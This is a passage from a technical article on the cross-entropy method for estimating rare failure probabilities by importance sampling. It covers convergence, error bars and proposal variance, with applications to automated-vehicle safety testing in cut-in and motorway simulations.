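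The number of elite samples has to grow with the number of parameters. For optimisation problems, de Boer and colleagues suggest 5 to 10 runs per parameter in some cases. They suggest a ρ of around 0.01 for problems with n ≥ 100 variables and around ln(n)/n for smaller ones. Estimation needs more samples than these rules give, because unequal weights make the elite samples less informative.

Kroese and colleagues give an example in which the fit has too little data. A system has 80 parts, each of which breaks with probability 0.1, and it fails if at least 48 break. The failure probability is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. With 10,000 runs per round and ρ = 0.01, the method had to fit 80 probabilities to about 100 elite samples. It reached the threshold in the fifth round, but the fitted probabilities varied widely around the best value of 0.6. A typical final estimate from 50,000 runs was 3 × 10⁻²⁸,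 less than half the true value. Kroese and colleagues note that 100,000 runs per round would improve the result considerably.

### When the level stops rising

Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein work out an example in which the level can stall below the failure threshold. Applied to the sensor delays, it describes a car with n redundant sensors that fails only if every one of them is late by at least γ. The delays are independent and exponential with nominal mean u, and the proposal gives them all the same mean, v. The shortest of the n delays exceeds s with probability e^(−ns/v), so the next level is v ln(1/ρ)/n, or γ if that is lower. The refitted mean is the level plus u:

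$$v_t = \min\left\{\gamma,\; \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{n}\, v_{t-1}\right\} + u .$$

If ln(1/ρ) is less than n, each increase in the mean is smaller than the one before, and the sequence can converge before the level reaches γ. It reaches γ only if

$$\rho \le \exp\left(-\frac{n\gamma}{\gamma + u}\right) .$$

For four sensors with a mean delay of 0.1 seconds and a threshold of 0.345 seconds, the failure probability is one in a million and the upper limit on ρ is 0.045. With ρ = 0.1, the levels are 0.058, 0.091, 0.110 and so on, and they never rise above 0.136 seconds. With ρ = 0.01, the levels are 0.115, 0.248 and 0.345 seconds, and the method finishes in three rounds.

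The limit of 4.5 percent is also the share of runs that fail under the best proposal in this family, which has a mean delay of γ + u. Since fewer than a tenth of the runs exceed the threshold even under that proposal, an elite fraction of 10 percent is too large. An elite fraction of at most e^(−n), or 1.8 percent for four sensors, works for every threshold. In a real simulator, the analyst doesn't know the limit in advance.

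Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein therefore let the algorithm adjust ρ and N as it runs. If the level has not risen by a chosen minimum amount, the algorithm lowers ρ until it does. If even the most dangerous run in the sample is not dangerous enough, the algorithm increases N and draws a new sample. They prove that this version reaches γ after a finite number of rounds with probability one, provided that every proposal in the family has some chance of producing a failure. Kroese and colleagues cite a related result from Rubinstein and Kroese's 2004 book, that the basic algorithm reaches γ if ρ is small enough and exact quantiles and averages replace the sampled ones. *A study on the cross-entropy method for rare-event probability estimation* establishes convergence properties for a version that doesn't assume any particular family.

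The guarantee for the adaptive version doesn't limit the number of samples the algorithm may need. Its proof uses the fact that once ρ is below the current proposal's failure probability and N is large enough, the level reaches γ immediately. If the current proposal were still the nominal distribution, this would amount to finding failures by plain Monte Carlo. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein suggest treating the adjustments to ρ and N as a warning, and halting the algorithm if ρ becomes too small or N too large.

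Reaching γ does not guarantee a good estimate either. In their experiments, ten jobs passed through five machines with 50 random processing times, and with ρ = 0.1 the levels never stalled. For the rarest event, the estimates from 100 repetitions averaged 3.0 × 10⁻²⁷, but the confidence interval extended 2.9 × 10⁻²⁷ in each direction.

Restrictions on the proposal can also make the level stall. Lorek and colleagues keep the covariance of each Gaussian in their mixture above half the nominal covariance, which guarantees that the final estimate has finite variance. They found that enforcing this bound throughout could make the levels stop rising too early, so their algorithm relaxes it when progress stalls and restores it for the last fit.

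### Smoothed updates and stopping

Many implementations move only part of the way to each new fit. If v̂ is the result of the weighted fit, the next parameters are

$$v_t = \alpha \hat v + (1 - \alpha)\, v_{t-1} ,$$

with α between 0 and 1. De Boer and colleagues found values from 0.4 to 0.9 best in optimisation problems. Smoothing matters most for discrete disturbances, where the plain update can set a probability to zero for good. With α = 0.7, a type of vehicle that is absent from the elite samples keeps 30 percent of its previous probability.

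O'Kelly and colleagues smooth the update as part of the fit, by fitting the new proposal to a mixture of the elite distribution and the current proposal. For exponential families, this smooths the averages of the sufficient statistics.

Smoothing makes the threshold rise more slowly. With α = 0.7, the Gaussian example takes four rounds, and the final mean is 3.98 instead of 4.23. The lower mean hardly changes the number of runs needed for the final estimate. In problems where the difference matters, the analyst can add another round with the threshold at γ.

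The basic algorithm stops when the level reaches γ. O'Kelly and colleagues instead run a fixed number of rounds. For each proposal, they find the lowest score among the most dangerous fraction ρ of its runs, and they choose the proposal for which that score is highest. They report that this consistently works better than taking the last proposal or an average of the proposals.

A proposal that produces more failures can still give a worse estimate. In the Gaussian example, a proposal with mean 8 makes more than 99.99 percent of runs fail, yet estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 1 percent would take about 110 million runs. This is because most runs land far beyond 4, where nominal failures almost never occur. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves that the share of runs that fail under a proposal is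 at least e^(−D), where D is the divergence from the ideal proposal. A small divergence therefore guarantees frequent failures, but the converse doesn't hold.

For optimisation, De Boer and colleagues use a different stopping rule and stop when the level has stayed the same for several rounds, for example five. In estimation, an unchanged level below γ means that the method has stalled.

### Why the refit keeps its weights

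If step 5 left out the weights, each round would fit the new proposal to the previous proposal restricted to runs above the current level, rather than to the nominal distribution restricted to those runs. The previous proposal already favours dangerous runs. Leaving out the weights would not bias the final estimate, which has its own weights.

In the Gaussian example, the unweighted means are 1.76, 3.51 and 4.64, and the final estimate needs 53,000 runs instead of 45,000. The increase is small because the method stops there. Further rounds at the failure threshold would raise the unweighted mean to 5.08, then 5.34, and it would keep growing. The weighted mean would stay at 4.23, apart from sampling noise, because its target no longer changes.

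An unweighted refit causes a different problem for disturbances that have no effect on failure. It starts from the previous round's estimate of their distribution, so errors accumulate, whereas a weighted refit estimates their nominal distribution afresh in each round. With 100 elite samples, an unweighted refit shifts the mean of an irrelevant Gaussian disturbance by a random step of about 0.1 standard deviations per round. These shifts make the final weights more variable without making failures more common.

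This drift is harmless in optimisation, where the starting distribution is arbitrary. De Boer and colleagues explain that each round of the optimisation version poses a new problem, defined by the latest proposal instead of the original one. The proposals often shrink towards a single point, which is then the solution. A single point would be useless as a proposal for estimating P, because it would miss every other failure.

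When there are many disturbances, a few elite samples can carry most of the total weight. Lorek and colleagues avoid this by refitting without weights until the level reaches γ, then restoring the weights to fit the proposal to the actual failures. This final fit is sound as long as the unweighted refits have not excluded any of the failures, because the weighted fit has the same target whichever proposal supplied the runs.

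### Replacing the hard cut

With ρ = 0.1, the refit ignores 90 percent of the runs, although each of them took a full simulation. A run just below the level counts for nothing, even if it is almost identical to one just above. The improved cross-entropy method uses all the runs. Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, set it out alongside the standard method. It replaces the indicator with a smooth function, such as

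$$f(x; s) = \Phi\left(\frac{S(x) - \gamma}{s}\right) .$$

This is the probability that S(x) plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation s would reach γ. When s is large, f is close to one half for all runs, and the refit stays near the nominal distribution. As s falls to zero, f becomes the indicator of failure. The method keeps γ fixed and reduces s from round to round. Each refit maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, f(x_i; s_t) \ln q(x_i; v) ,$$

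so the update formulas stay the same, with wᵢf(xᵢ; sₜ) in place of the weights and all N runs in place of the failed ones. A logistic curve can replace Φ.

To choose s, the method measures how unequal the products wᵢf(xᵢ; s) are by their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It picks the s below the previous one that brings this coefficient closest to a target, δ. The simulator has already supplied every S(xᵢ), so trying different values of s requires no new runs. When the coefficient is δ, the N runs are worth roughly N/(1 + δ²) equally weighted ones. In the first round, where all the weights are 1, a hard cut at ρ = 0.1 gives a coefficient of 3.

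With δ = 1.5, the first round of the Gaussian example gives s = 1.73 and a refitted mean of 1.19. The second gives s of about 0.9 and a mean of about 2.4. The standard method's mean moves faster, to 1.76 after the first round and 3.32 after the second, but its first refit uses only 100 of the 1,000 runs, while each smooth refit uses the equivalent of about 310.

The stopping rule compares the smooth function with the real indicator. For each run from the current proposal, the method computes **1**{S(x) ≥ γ}/f(x; s), and stops when the coefficient of variation of these ratios falls below δ. It then estimates P from the same N runs using the real indicator, so the smoothing introduces no bias. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) allows a separate tolerance for this test.

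The test can pass only if at least 31 percent of the runs fail, because the ratio is zero for every safe run and its coefficient of variation would otherwise stay above 1.5. The standard method with ρ = 0.1 needs only 10 percent. In the example with four sensors, 4.5 percent of runs fail under the best proposal, so δ would have to be at least 4.6 for the test to pass. The smooth version uses the simulations better but still needs a proposal family that can make failures common.

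Gao and Karniadakis report that the improved method converges quickly for moderately small probabilities but needs many more rounds for extremely small ones. They attribute this to proposals that rarely produce extreme values. Their version, Safe-ICE, adds a component that produces extreme values more often.

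## The final estimate and its error bar

When the refitting ends, the analyst fixes the proposal q and draws N₁ new runs from it. Each run contributes zᵢ = **1**{S(xᵢ) ≥ γ} w(xᵢ), which is its importance weight if it fails and zero if it is safe. The estimate P̂ is the average of these contributions, and their sample variance is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N_1 - 1}\sum_{i=1}^{N_1}\left(z_i - \hat P\right)^2 .$$

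Safe runs count as zeros in both the estimate P̂ and the sample standard deviation s. The standard error is s/√N₁, where N₁ is the number of runs in the final sample, and dividing it by P̂ gives the estimated relative error. The usual 95 percent confidence interval is P̂ ± 1.96 s/√N₁. For the ten-activity project of Kroese and colleagues, the 2 percent relative error gives an interval from 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.79 × 10⁻⁶.

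This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which makes the average of many independent terms roughly Gaussian if their variance is finite. It also needs s² to be close to the true variance. *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* (Blanchet, Glynn and colleagues, 2007) notes that the variance is often harder to estimate than the mean, because the accuracy of s² depends on the fourth power of the weights. In the example where a run fails when a standard Gaussian disturbance reaches 4, 10,000 runs from a proposal with mean 4.23 and variance 1 give P to within 2.1 percent and the variance to within 2.9 percent (one standard deviation in each case). Both are accurate because no failing run has a weight above 11 times P.

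In other problems, a few failing runs have very large weights. A sample that lacks these runs gives an estimate that is too low and an s that is too small. When the interval misses the true failure probability, it therefore tends to lie below it, which makes the system look safer than it is.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted failures that would give the same precision. With F for the set of failed runs,

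$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in F} w_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i \in F} w_i^2} .$$

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals the number of failures when all the weights are the same, and is close to 1 when one run has nearly all the weight. In the Gaussian example, about 5,900 of 10,000 runs fail, and they are equivalent to about 1,800 equally weighted failures. Substituting the definition of n_eff into the formula for s² shows that the squared relative error is approximately 1/n_eff − 1/N₁. The effective sample size and the estimated relative error therefore carry the same information, so a good value of one is not independent evidence for the other.

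Many textbooks define the effective sample size over all runs, including safe ones. The course notes *Monte Carlo Integration and Variance Reduction* give it as N/(1 + Var_q(w)). This measures how well the sample represents the whole nominal distribution, but a proposal for rare failures is not meant to represent all of it. In the Gaussian example, Var_q(w) is about 57 million, so the formula gives an effective sample size far below one for 10,000 runs, even though the estimated failure probability is accurate to about 2 percent.

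A low n_eff means that a few runs carry most of the weight. A high n_eff is weaker evidence, because it describes only the runs that occurred. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version of this for the estimated variance. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance has very probably fallen below it, however poor the proposal is, and this size doesn't depend on the proposal. Their bound on the size is astronomically large, so the theorem matters mainly in principle, but they also give a practical example. They used sequences of 100 fair-coin tosses to estimate a quantity, known to be 1, for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples and was misleading about the actual error.

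One diagnostic is the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, with the result accepted if this average is below, say, 1 percent. This check can fail when half of the target's probability sits on one point out of a very large number, because all the weights look equal until a sample hits that point. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both diagnostics use only the sampled weights, so neither can detect a failure mode that no run has reached.

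### Why the final runs are new

Given the earlier rounds, the final runs are independent draws from a fixed proposal, so the estimate is unbiased and the variance formula applies. Reusing the last fitting round's runs with weights from the newly fitted proposal would be a mistake, because those runs came from the previous one.

The analyst could instead keep the weights of the previous proposal. The resulting estimate is nearly right, but the algorithm stops at a round only if enough of its runs fail, so the last round tends to contain too many failures. This matters when the fraction of runs that fail in the last round is close to the fraction required for stopping. The effect is negligible in the Gaussian example, where 25 percent of runs fail in the last round and stopping requires only 10 percent.

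Discarding the earlier rounds wastes simulation time when each run takes minutes, so some methods pool the estimates from all rounds. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, each round's estimate is unbiased given the rounds before it, so the estimates are uncorrelated. The best combination then weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance. But using estimated variances would favor rounds that happened to miss the samples with large importance weights, which would bias the result downward.

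Owen and Zhou, in *The Square Root Rule for Adaptive Importance Sampling*, avoid this by weighting round k in proportion to √k, regardless of the data. They show that if the variance falls as k⁻ʸ, for any y between 0 and 1, the pooled estimate has at most 9/8 of the lowest possible variance. In the early rounds of the cross-entropy method, the variance falls much faster than that. In the Gaussian example, the variance per run, in units of P², is about 32,000 in round 1, 92 in round 2 and 6.6 in round 3. With 1,000 runs per round, the first round would get 24 percent of the weight but would have a 97 percent chance of containing no failures, in which case the pooled estimate would be about 24 percent too low. The rule makes more sense for rounds after the level has reached γ.

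Another approach is to treat all the runs as one sample from a mixture of the proposals, and to weight each run by p(x) divided by the average of the proposal densities at x. This is a form of multiple importance sampling, which He and Owen (2014) study in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*. A run that lands far in the tail of an early proposal no longer gets a huge weight if a later proposal covers that region. However, later proposals depend on earlier runs, so the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. Tuffin and Ridder (2012), in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*, say that the resulting correlation complicates the error analysis, and they study only methods that learn first and estimate afterwards.

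### A proposal with infinite variance

The interval can be unjustified even with a fresh sample. In the Gaussian example, fitting both the mean and the variance gives a proposal with mean m = 4.23 and variance σ² = 0.047. This proposal looks excellent because 85 percent of its runs fail and its divergence from the ideal proposal is 0.38, compared with 1.43 when the variance stays at 1.

The variance of the estimate depends on the integral of p²/q over the failures. Leaving out constants,

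$$\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)} \propto \exp\left(-x^2 + \frac{(x - m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) .$$

The coefficient of x² in the exponent is 1/(2σ²) − 1. If σ² is below one half, this coefficient is positive, so the expression grows without limit as x increases and the integral is infinite. Here the coefficient is 9.7, so the variance is infinite, although the estimate is still unbiased. Beh and colleagues work out which powers of the weights have finite averages for this kind of proposal. In this example, only powers below about 1.05 do, and the variance depends on the average of the squared weights.

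The weights are small where the proposal usually samples, and they explode further out:

| Disturbance x | Weight at x, as a multiple of P | Share of runs beyond x | Share of P beyond x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.9 | 85% | 100% |
| 5.0 | 16 | 1 in 5,900 | 0.9% |
| 5.3 | 1,300 | 1 in 3 million | 0.2% |
| 5.5 | 66,000 | 1 in 550 million | 0.06% |

Of 10,000 runs, only about one is likely to land beyond 5.03. Failures beyond that point make up 0.8 percent of P, and the estimate usually misses most of that share. Random variation among the other runs adds an error of about the same size, so the total error is typically around 1 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for the proposal with variance 1. But about one in 300 samples of 10,000 runs contains a run beyond 5.3, which adds at least 13 percent to the estimate. About one in 55,000 contains a run beyond 5.5, which adds more than six times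 the true value.

The missing share shrinks slowly as the number of runs grows. With a million runs it is about 0.24 percent, a third of what it was, whereas an ordinary standard error would have fallen to a tenth. The estimated relative error is then only about 0.12 percent, so the true value often lies near or above the upper end of the 95 percent interval. With the same number of runs, the proposal with variance 1 has a relative error of 0.21 percent, and its interval is sound.

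The diagnostics do not reveal the problem. With 10,000 runs, the effective sample size is typically about 5,900, more than three times that of the sound proposal, and the largest weight is about 0.2 percent of the total. The reliable check is to compare the fitted variance with half the nominal variance.

Beh and colleagues explain how such a proposal can be accurate yet badly behaved. They prove that the estimate converges to P if and only if the weight of a typical failure, divided by N₁P, goes to zero, so a few extreme failures do not prevent convergence. For a Gaussian failure region bounded by a plane, the fitted Gaussian meets this condition as failures become rarer, as long as the number of runs grows, however slowly. Plain Monte Carlo needs many more than 1/P runs to converge. But they conjecture that once both methods have enough runs to converge, plain Monte Carlo may converge faster.

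### Repairing the proposal

Lorek and colleagues use the simplest repair, which is to set a floor on the variance at half its nominal value. With several independent disturbances of nominal variance 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the proposal's covariance matrix must exceed one half, so that the proposal is wide enough in every direction. A narrower proposal is safe only if the failures are confined in the narrow direction, for example because a sensor physically cannot report an error above some limit.

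A heavier-tailed family, such as Student's t distribution, works without a floor. Its density falls more slowly than the Gaussian's, so p/q goes to zero far from the centre instead of growing without bound. Gao and Karniadakis also add a heavy-tailed component to speed up the search, but they reduce its share each round.

A defensive mixture leaves the fitted proposal alone and adds some runs from the nominal distribution. The analyst draws each run from p with probability α and from q otherwise, and uses the density of the mixture in every weight:

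$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\alpha\, p(x) + (1 - \alpha)\, q(x)} \le \frac{p(x)}{\alpha\, p(x)} = \frac{1}{\alpha} .$$

Hesterberg (1995) introduced the idea under this name in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. Since the weights cannot exceed 1/α, the mean square of z is at most P/α, so N₁ runs are never less precise than αN₁ plain Monte Carlo runs. The mixture's density is also at least (1 − α)q(x), so the mean square is at most 1/(1 − α) times what q alone would give, an increase of at most 11 percent when α = 0.1. Owen and Zhou (2000), cited by He and Owen, proved a stronger result for mixtures of several proposals. It uses the proposal densities as control variates, quantities with known averages that cancel part of the noise, and bounds the variance relative to that of the best proposal, even if nobody knows which proposal is best.

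For very rare failures, however, a bound of 1/α is weak. With α = 0.1 a weight can be as large as 10, which is more than 300,000 times P in the Gaussian example. The number of runs needed for a relative error of 1 percent shows the effect:

| Proposal | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Nominal distribution (plain Monte Carlo) | 316 million |
| Fitted Gaussian, variance 0.047 | No finite number |
| 90% fitted Gaussian, 10% nominal | 1.5 million |
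| Gaussian with mean 4.23, variance 1 | 45,000 |
| Gaussian with mean 4.23, variance 0.6 | 33,000 |
| 90% fitted Gaussian, 10% Gaussian with mean 4.23, variance 1 | 7,000 |

Mixing in the nominal distribution helps less than mixing in a wide distribution centred on the failures, because the nominal distribution almost never generates the problematic failures beyond 5.3. Finite variance alone also doesn't make the interval reliable. With 10,000 runs from the defensive mixture, the true relative error is 12 percent, but the error estimated from a typical sample is about 1 percent, because the sample contains none of the runs with large weights. The nominal component is still worth including because it protects against failures far from the fitted proposal, and the mixture can include the wide distribution as well.

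### What theory guarantees

The standard guarantee in rare-event simulation is bounded relative error, which means that the relative error of a single run stays below some constant as the failure probability goes to zero. The number of runs needed for a given precision therefore does not grow. Blanchet and colleagues also describe logarithmic efficiency, a weaker property that allows the relative error to grow slowly. The Gaussian proposal with variance 1 has only the weaker property. Moving the threshold from 4 to 8 makes failure 50 billion times rarer and roughly doubles the number of runs needed. *Bounded Relative Error Importance Sampling and Rare Event Simulation* (2010) shows that exponential families can achieve bounded relative error when their sufficient statistic matches the tail of the nominal distribution.

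These properties describe a proposal with fixed parameters, but the cross-entropy method learns its parameters from random runs. Tuffin and Ridder show how much this can matter by estimating the probability, about 1 percent, that an exponential variable with mean 1 falls below 0.01. In each of 100 experiments, they fitted the proposal using one round of 1,000 nominal runs, then drew a million runs for the estimate. Each fit relied on only about ten failures, and the variance in the worst experiment was more than eight times that in the best.

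They therefore define probabilistic versions of the guarantee. The weak version, weak probabilistic bounded relative error, requires that for any probability below one, there is a single constant such that, at each level of rarity, the relative error stays below it with at least that probability. The strong version requires that, with at least that probability, one learned sequence of proposals keeps the relative error below the constant at all levels simultaneously. A sufficient condition is that some reference proposal has bounded relative error and that, with the required probability, its density on failing runs is at most a constant times the learned proposal's. They prove the weak version for the cross-entropy method on a simple queue with a fixed number of states. Their definitions don't account for the computation needed for learning, which may grow as failures become rarer.

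All these results concern limits. A safety case needs a statement about a particular number of runs, and Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one. A viable initial set is a set of starting conditions from which a controlled system meets its specification, and they bound the probability that a start drawn from a candidate set violates it. If no weight exceeds W, then with probability at least 1 − β,

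$$P \le \hat P + \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\beta)}{N_1}} + \frac{7\, W \ln(2/\beta)}{3 (N_1 - 1)} .$$

The bound assumes that the runs are independent draws from a proposal fixed beforehand, that the analyst can compute both the nominal and proposal densities, and that the nominal distribution covers only the candidate set. A defensive mixture caps the importance weights at W = 1/α. Unlike the usual interval, the bound holds for as few as two runs and does not assume that the average is Gaussian.

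Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated quadrotor with a violation probability of about 0.0137. With a million runs and β = 10⁻⁶, their upper bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from counting failures in plain Monte Carlo. In a cruise-control example with a probability of 0.00845, the gap between the bound and the true probability shrank almost in proportion to 1/N₁, compared with roughly 1/√N₁ for plain Monte Carlo.

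Both probabilities are around 1 percent, and the advantage does not carry over to very rare failures because the last term of the bound does not depend on how good the proposal is. At 95 percent confidence, that term is about 8.6W/N₁. W is at least 1 for a defensive mixture, so certifying a probability below one in a million takes at least 8.6 million runs, while plain Monte Carlo needs 3 million if none of them fails. This limitation is hard to avoid for a black box, because failures that the fitted proposal does not favour appear at only α times their nominal rate.

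Knowing where failures cannot occur can tighten the upper bound. If the analyst could prove that no disturbance below 4 causes a failure in the Gaussian example, the weights of failing runs under the proposal with variance 1 would be at most 11 times P. About 5,000 runs would then bring the upper bound to within roughly 10 percent of the estimate.

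## Sampling the conditions of a scenario: driving and aircraft encounters

In its simplest use, the method samples a few numbers before each run, such as a gap and a speed, and the simulator computes the rest. The proposal distribution then has few parameters, and an engineer can see directly which starting conditions it makes more likely. The first applications to automated driving, between 2016 and 2018, worked this way.

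### Recorded cut-ins

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, estimated how often an automated car would hit a human-driven car that cuts in ahead of it. They built the nominal distribution from a field trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which 98 ordinary cars carried equipment that measured the distance to vehicles ahead. The trial recorded 403,581 lane changes in front of these cars. The model uses only the 173,692 in which the car behind was closing in on the one ahead.

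Three numbers describe each cut-in at the moment the other car crosses the lane marking: that car's speed, the range (the gap between the two cars), and the time to collision (the range divided by the closing speed). Together they determine the speed of the car behind. If the range is 20 metres and the time to collision is 4 seconds, the car behind is travelling 5 metres per second faster than the car ahead.

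Dangerous cut-ins have a short range and a short time to collision. Zhao and colleagues modelled the reciprocals, a = 1/range and b = 1/(time to collision), so that dangerous cases lie in the upper tail. They chose a Pareto distribution for a, after comparing 17 types, and an exponential distribution for b, whose mean falls as the other car's speed rises. At a given speed, a and b were nearly independent, so the nominal density is the product of their densities.

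The proposal keeps the recorded speeds and draws a and b from exponential distributions with adjustable means. The speed cancels in the importance weight, which leaves

$$w = \frac{p_A(a)\, p_B(b)}{q_A(a)\, q_B(b)} .$$

Each refit sets the two means to the weighted averages of a and b over the failed runs, with separate fits for low, medium and high speeds. An exponential proposal for a makes the refit simple, but a Pareto density falls much more slowly than an exponential one, so the weights grow very quickly at short ranges. The variance is finite only because the model excludes ranges below 0.1 metres.

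The tested car was also simulated, with adaptive cruise control and an emergency braking system modelled on a 2011 Volvo V60. Zhao and colleagues estimated the probabilities of a conflict, a crash and an injury. A conflict occurs when the tested car enters a zone that reaches 30 feet behind the other car, and a crash occurs when the distance between the cars falls to zero. To estimate the probability of injury, they weighted each crash by the probability of a moderate to fatal injury at its impact speed.

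Each round used 100 runs for conflicts or 500 for crashes, then refitted the proposal to the conflicts or crashes that occurred. There was no moving threshold, so even the first proposal had to produce some of these events. For conflicts, which depend mainly on distance, the fit raised the mean of a by about 0.12 per metre and left b almost unchanged. For crashes, which depend on whether the emergency brake has enough time, it changed b and left a almost unchanged.

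### What the acceleration counts

Zhao and colleagues stopped sampling once the 80 percent confidence interval extended no more than 20 percent to either side of the estimate, which corresponds to a relative error of about 16 percent. To estimate the probability of a conflict, plain Monte Carlo took 5,900 runs and importance sampling took 364, about a sixteenth as many. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 41 conflicts for this precision, so roughly 0.7 percent of the cut-ins led to a conflict.

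The reported acceleration for conflicts is larger, about 2,770, because it is a ratio of distances. In the field trial, a closing cut-in occurred once every 7.64 miles, so 5,900 of them correspond to about 45,000 miles of driving. The 364 simulated cut-ins cover 16.4 miles, or about 72 metres each. Most of the acceleration, a factor of about 170, therefore comes from leaving out the uneventful driving between cut-ins, which plain Monte Carlo simulation of cut-ins also leaves out.

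| Event | Driving distance without acceleration (miles) | Simulated distance with acceleration (miles) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

The paper's abstract reports these ratios as "2,000 to 20,000." For crashes, 47.1 million miles correspond to about 6.2 million cut-ins, which implies a crash probability of about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per cut-in. If the accelerated crash runs were as long as the conflict runs, there were about 89,000 of them, and importance sampling alone reduced the number of cut-ins to simulate by a factor of about 70.

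The distances also leave out the runs used for fitting. Ten rounds of 100 runs at each of three speed levels would add 3,000 runs to the 364 for conflicts, bringing the total to more than half the number that plain Monte Carlo needs. For crashes, the fitting runs matter far less, because plain Monte Carlo needs millions of runs.

### Fitting the tail separately

The same group, Huang, Zhao and colleagues, soon revised the model in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017), where they identify two problems with using a single distribution for each variable. Nearly all recorded cut-ins are harmless, so the fitted curve mostly reflects those and can be badly wrong in the tail, where the crashes are. A single adjustable mean also gives the proposal distribution too little freedom to match the distribution of crashes.

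They therefore divided the range of each variable into pieces and fitted a separate distribution to each. For the reciprocal of the time to collision, for example, they used a mixture of two Gaussians for ordinary cut-ins and an exponential distribution for the tail. The proposal changes the share of runs that fall in each piece and tilts the distribution within each piece towards higher or lower values. This raises the number of parameters from 4 to 18.

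The shares follow the update for a discrete disturbance. Huang and colleagues suggest a minimum share, such as 1 percent, so that no piece's share drops permanently to zero. The tilts require a simple numerical search.

This version also moves the threshold between rounds, but without using elite samples. A run counts as a temporary failure if either the range or the time to collision falls below its limit. The analyst lowers both limits each round until only crashes count as failures. Each round used 1,000 runs.

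With the same stopping rule as before, the final estimate took 7,840 runs with the piecewise proposal, on average over ten repetitions, compared with 12,320 for a proposal using single exponential distributions. By the paper's calculation, plain Monte Carlo would need 55 million runs, about 7,000 times as many as the piecewise proposal. Fitting took another 24,000 runs for the piecewise proposal and 30,000 for the simpler one. Including fitting, the piecewise proposal took about a quarter fewer runs than the simpler one, and plain Monte Carlo would need about 1,700 times as many runs as the piecewise proposal.

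The estimated crash probability was 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ per cut-in, with an 80 percent confidence interval from 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate is about a ninth of the value implied by the 2016 distances, although both studies start from the same recorded cut-ins. The better fit in the tail may explain much of the difference, if both studies simulated the same car. The difference is far larger than the width of the confidence interval, which covers sampling error but not errors in the traffic model.

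### A simulated stretch of motorway

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the method to a much larger problem. Their simulator reproduces about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with the tested car and five others. They tested two neural-network driving systems. One relies mainly on lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. The other steers using rendered camera images and controls its speed with lidar.

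The nominal distribution covers the vehicles' starting conditions and how the surrounding cars drive. Each vehicle starts 80 to 120 metres along the road, within 25 centimetres of the centre of its lane, moving at 10 to 20 metres per second and facing within 3.6 degrees of straight ahead. Within these limits, each quantity follows a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which is symmetric, peaks in the middle and falls to zero at both ends. To model the surrounding cars, O'Kelly and colleagues trained several neural networks to imitate drivers recorded on the same road, then fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 404 weights in the last layer. Drawing a new set of weights changes the driving style. They describe the problem as having about 500 dimensions, although four starting values for each of six vehicles and 404 network weights make 428.

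Restrictions on the proposal are meant to keep the importance weights numerically stable and the driving realistic. The starting values have Beta distributions whose two parameters must stay between 1.5 and 7. The network weights keep their nominal covariance, and their means can each move by at most 0.01. For the lidar car, fitting took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, and the main results use an elite fraction of 1 percent. Camera runs were about 15 times slower, so fitting with the camera took 20 rounds of 1,000 runs.

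The learned proposal places the surrounding cars to box in the tested car and makes the cars behind it about 20 percent faster. Changes to the network weights make risky behaviour, such as lane changes and hard braking, more frequent.

The failure measure S is the negative of the shortest time to collision during the run. O'Kelly and colleagues measure this time from the centre of the tested car to the edge of another vehicle, so it is still above zero when the cars touch. Two runs in their example videos have the same shortest time, 0.23 seconds, but only one ends in a crash. The estimated probabilities are therefore not crash probabilities. Sideswipes give shorter times than front or rear collisions, so the runs that meet the strictest thresholds are mostly sideswipes.

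### Checking the estimates

For the lidar car, O'Kelly and colleagues compare 100,000 runs from the learned proposal with plain Monte Carlo samples of 100,000 and 1.3 million runs. The table shows the estimates per million runs, with their standard errors. The last column gives the difference between the cross-entropy estimate and the estimate from the larger plain sample, divided by the standard error of that difference.

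| Time to collision at most | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | +0.8 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 | −0.9 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 | −2.5 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 | −1.5 |

For the camera car, they compare about 50,000 runs with each method:

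| Time to collision at most | Plain | Cross-entropy | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 113 ± 46 | 59 ± 18 | −1.1 |
| 0.23 s | 206 ± 62 | 130 ± 29 | −1.1 |
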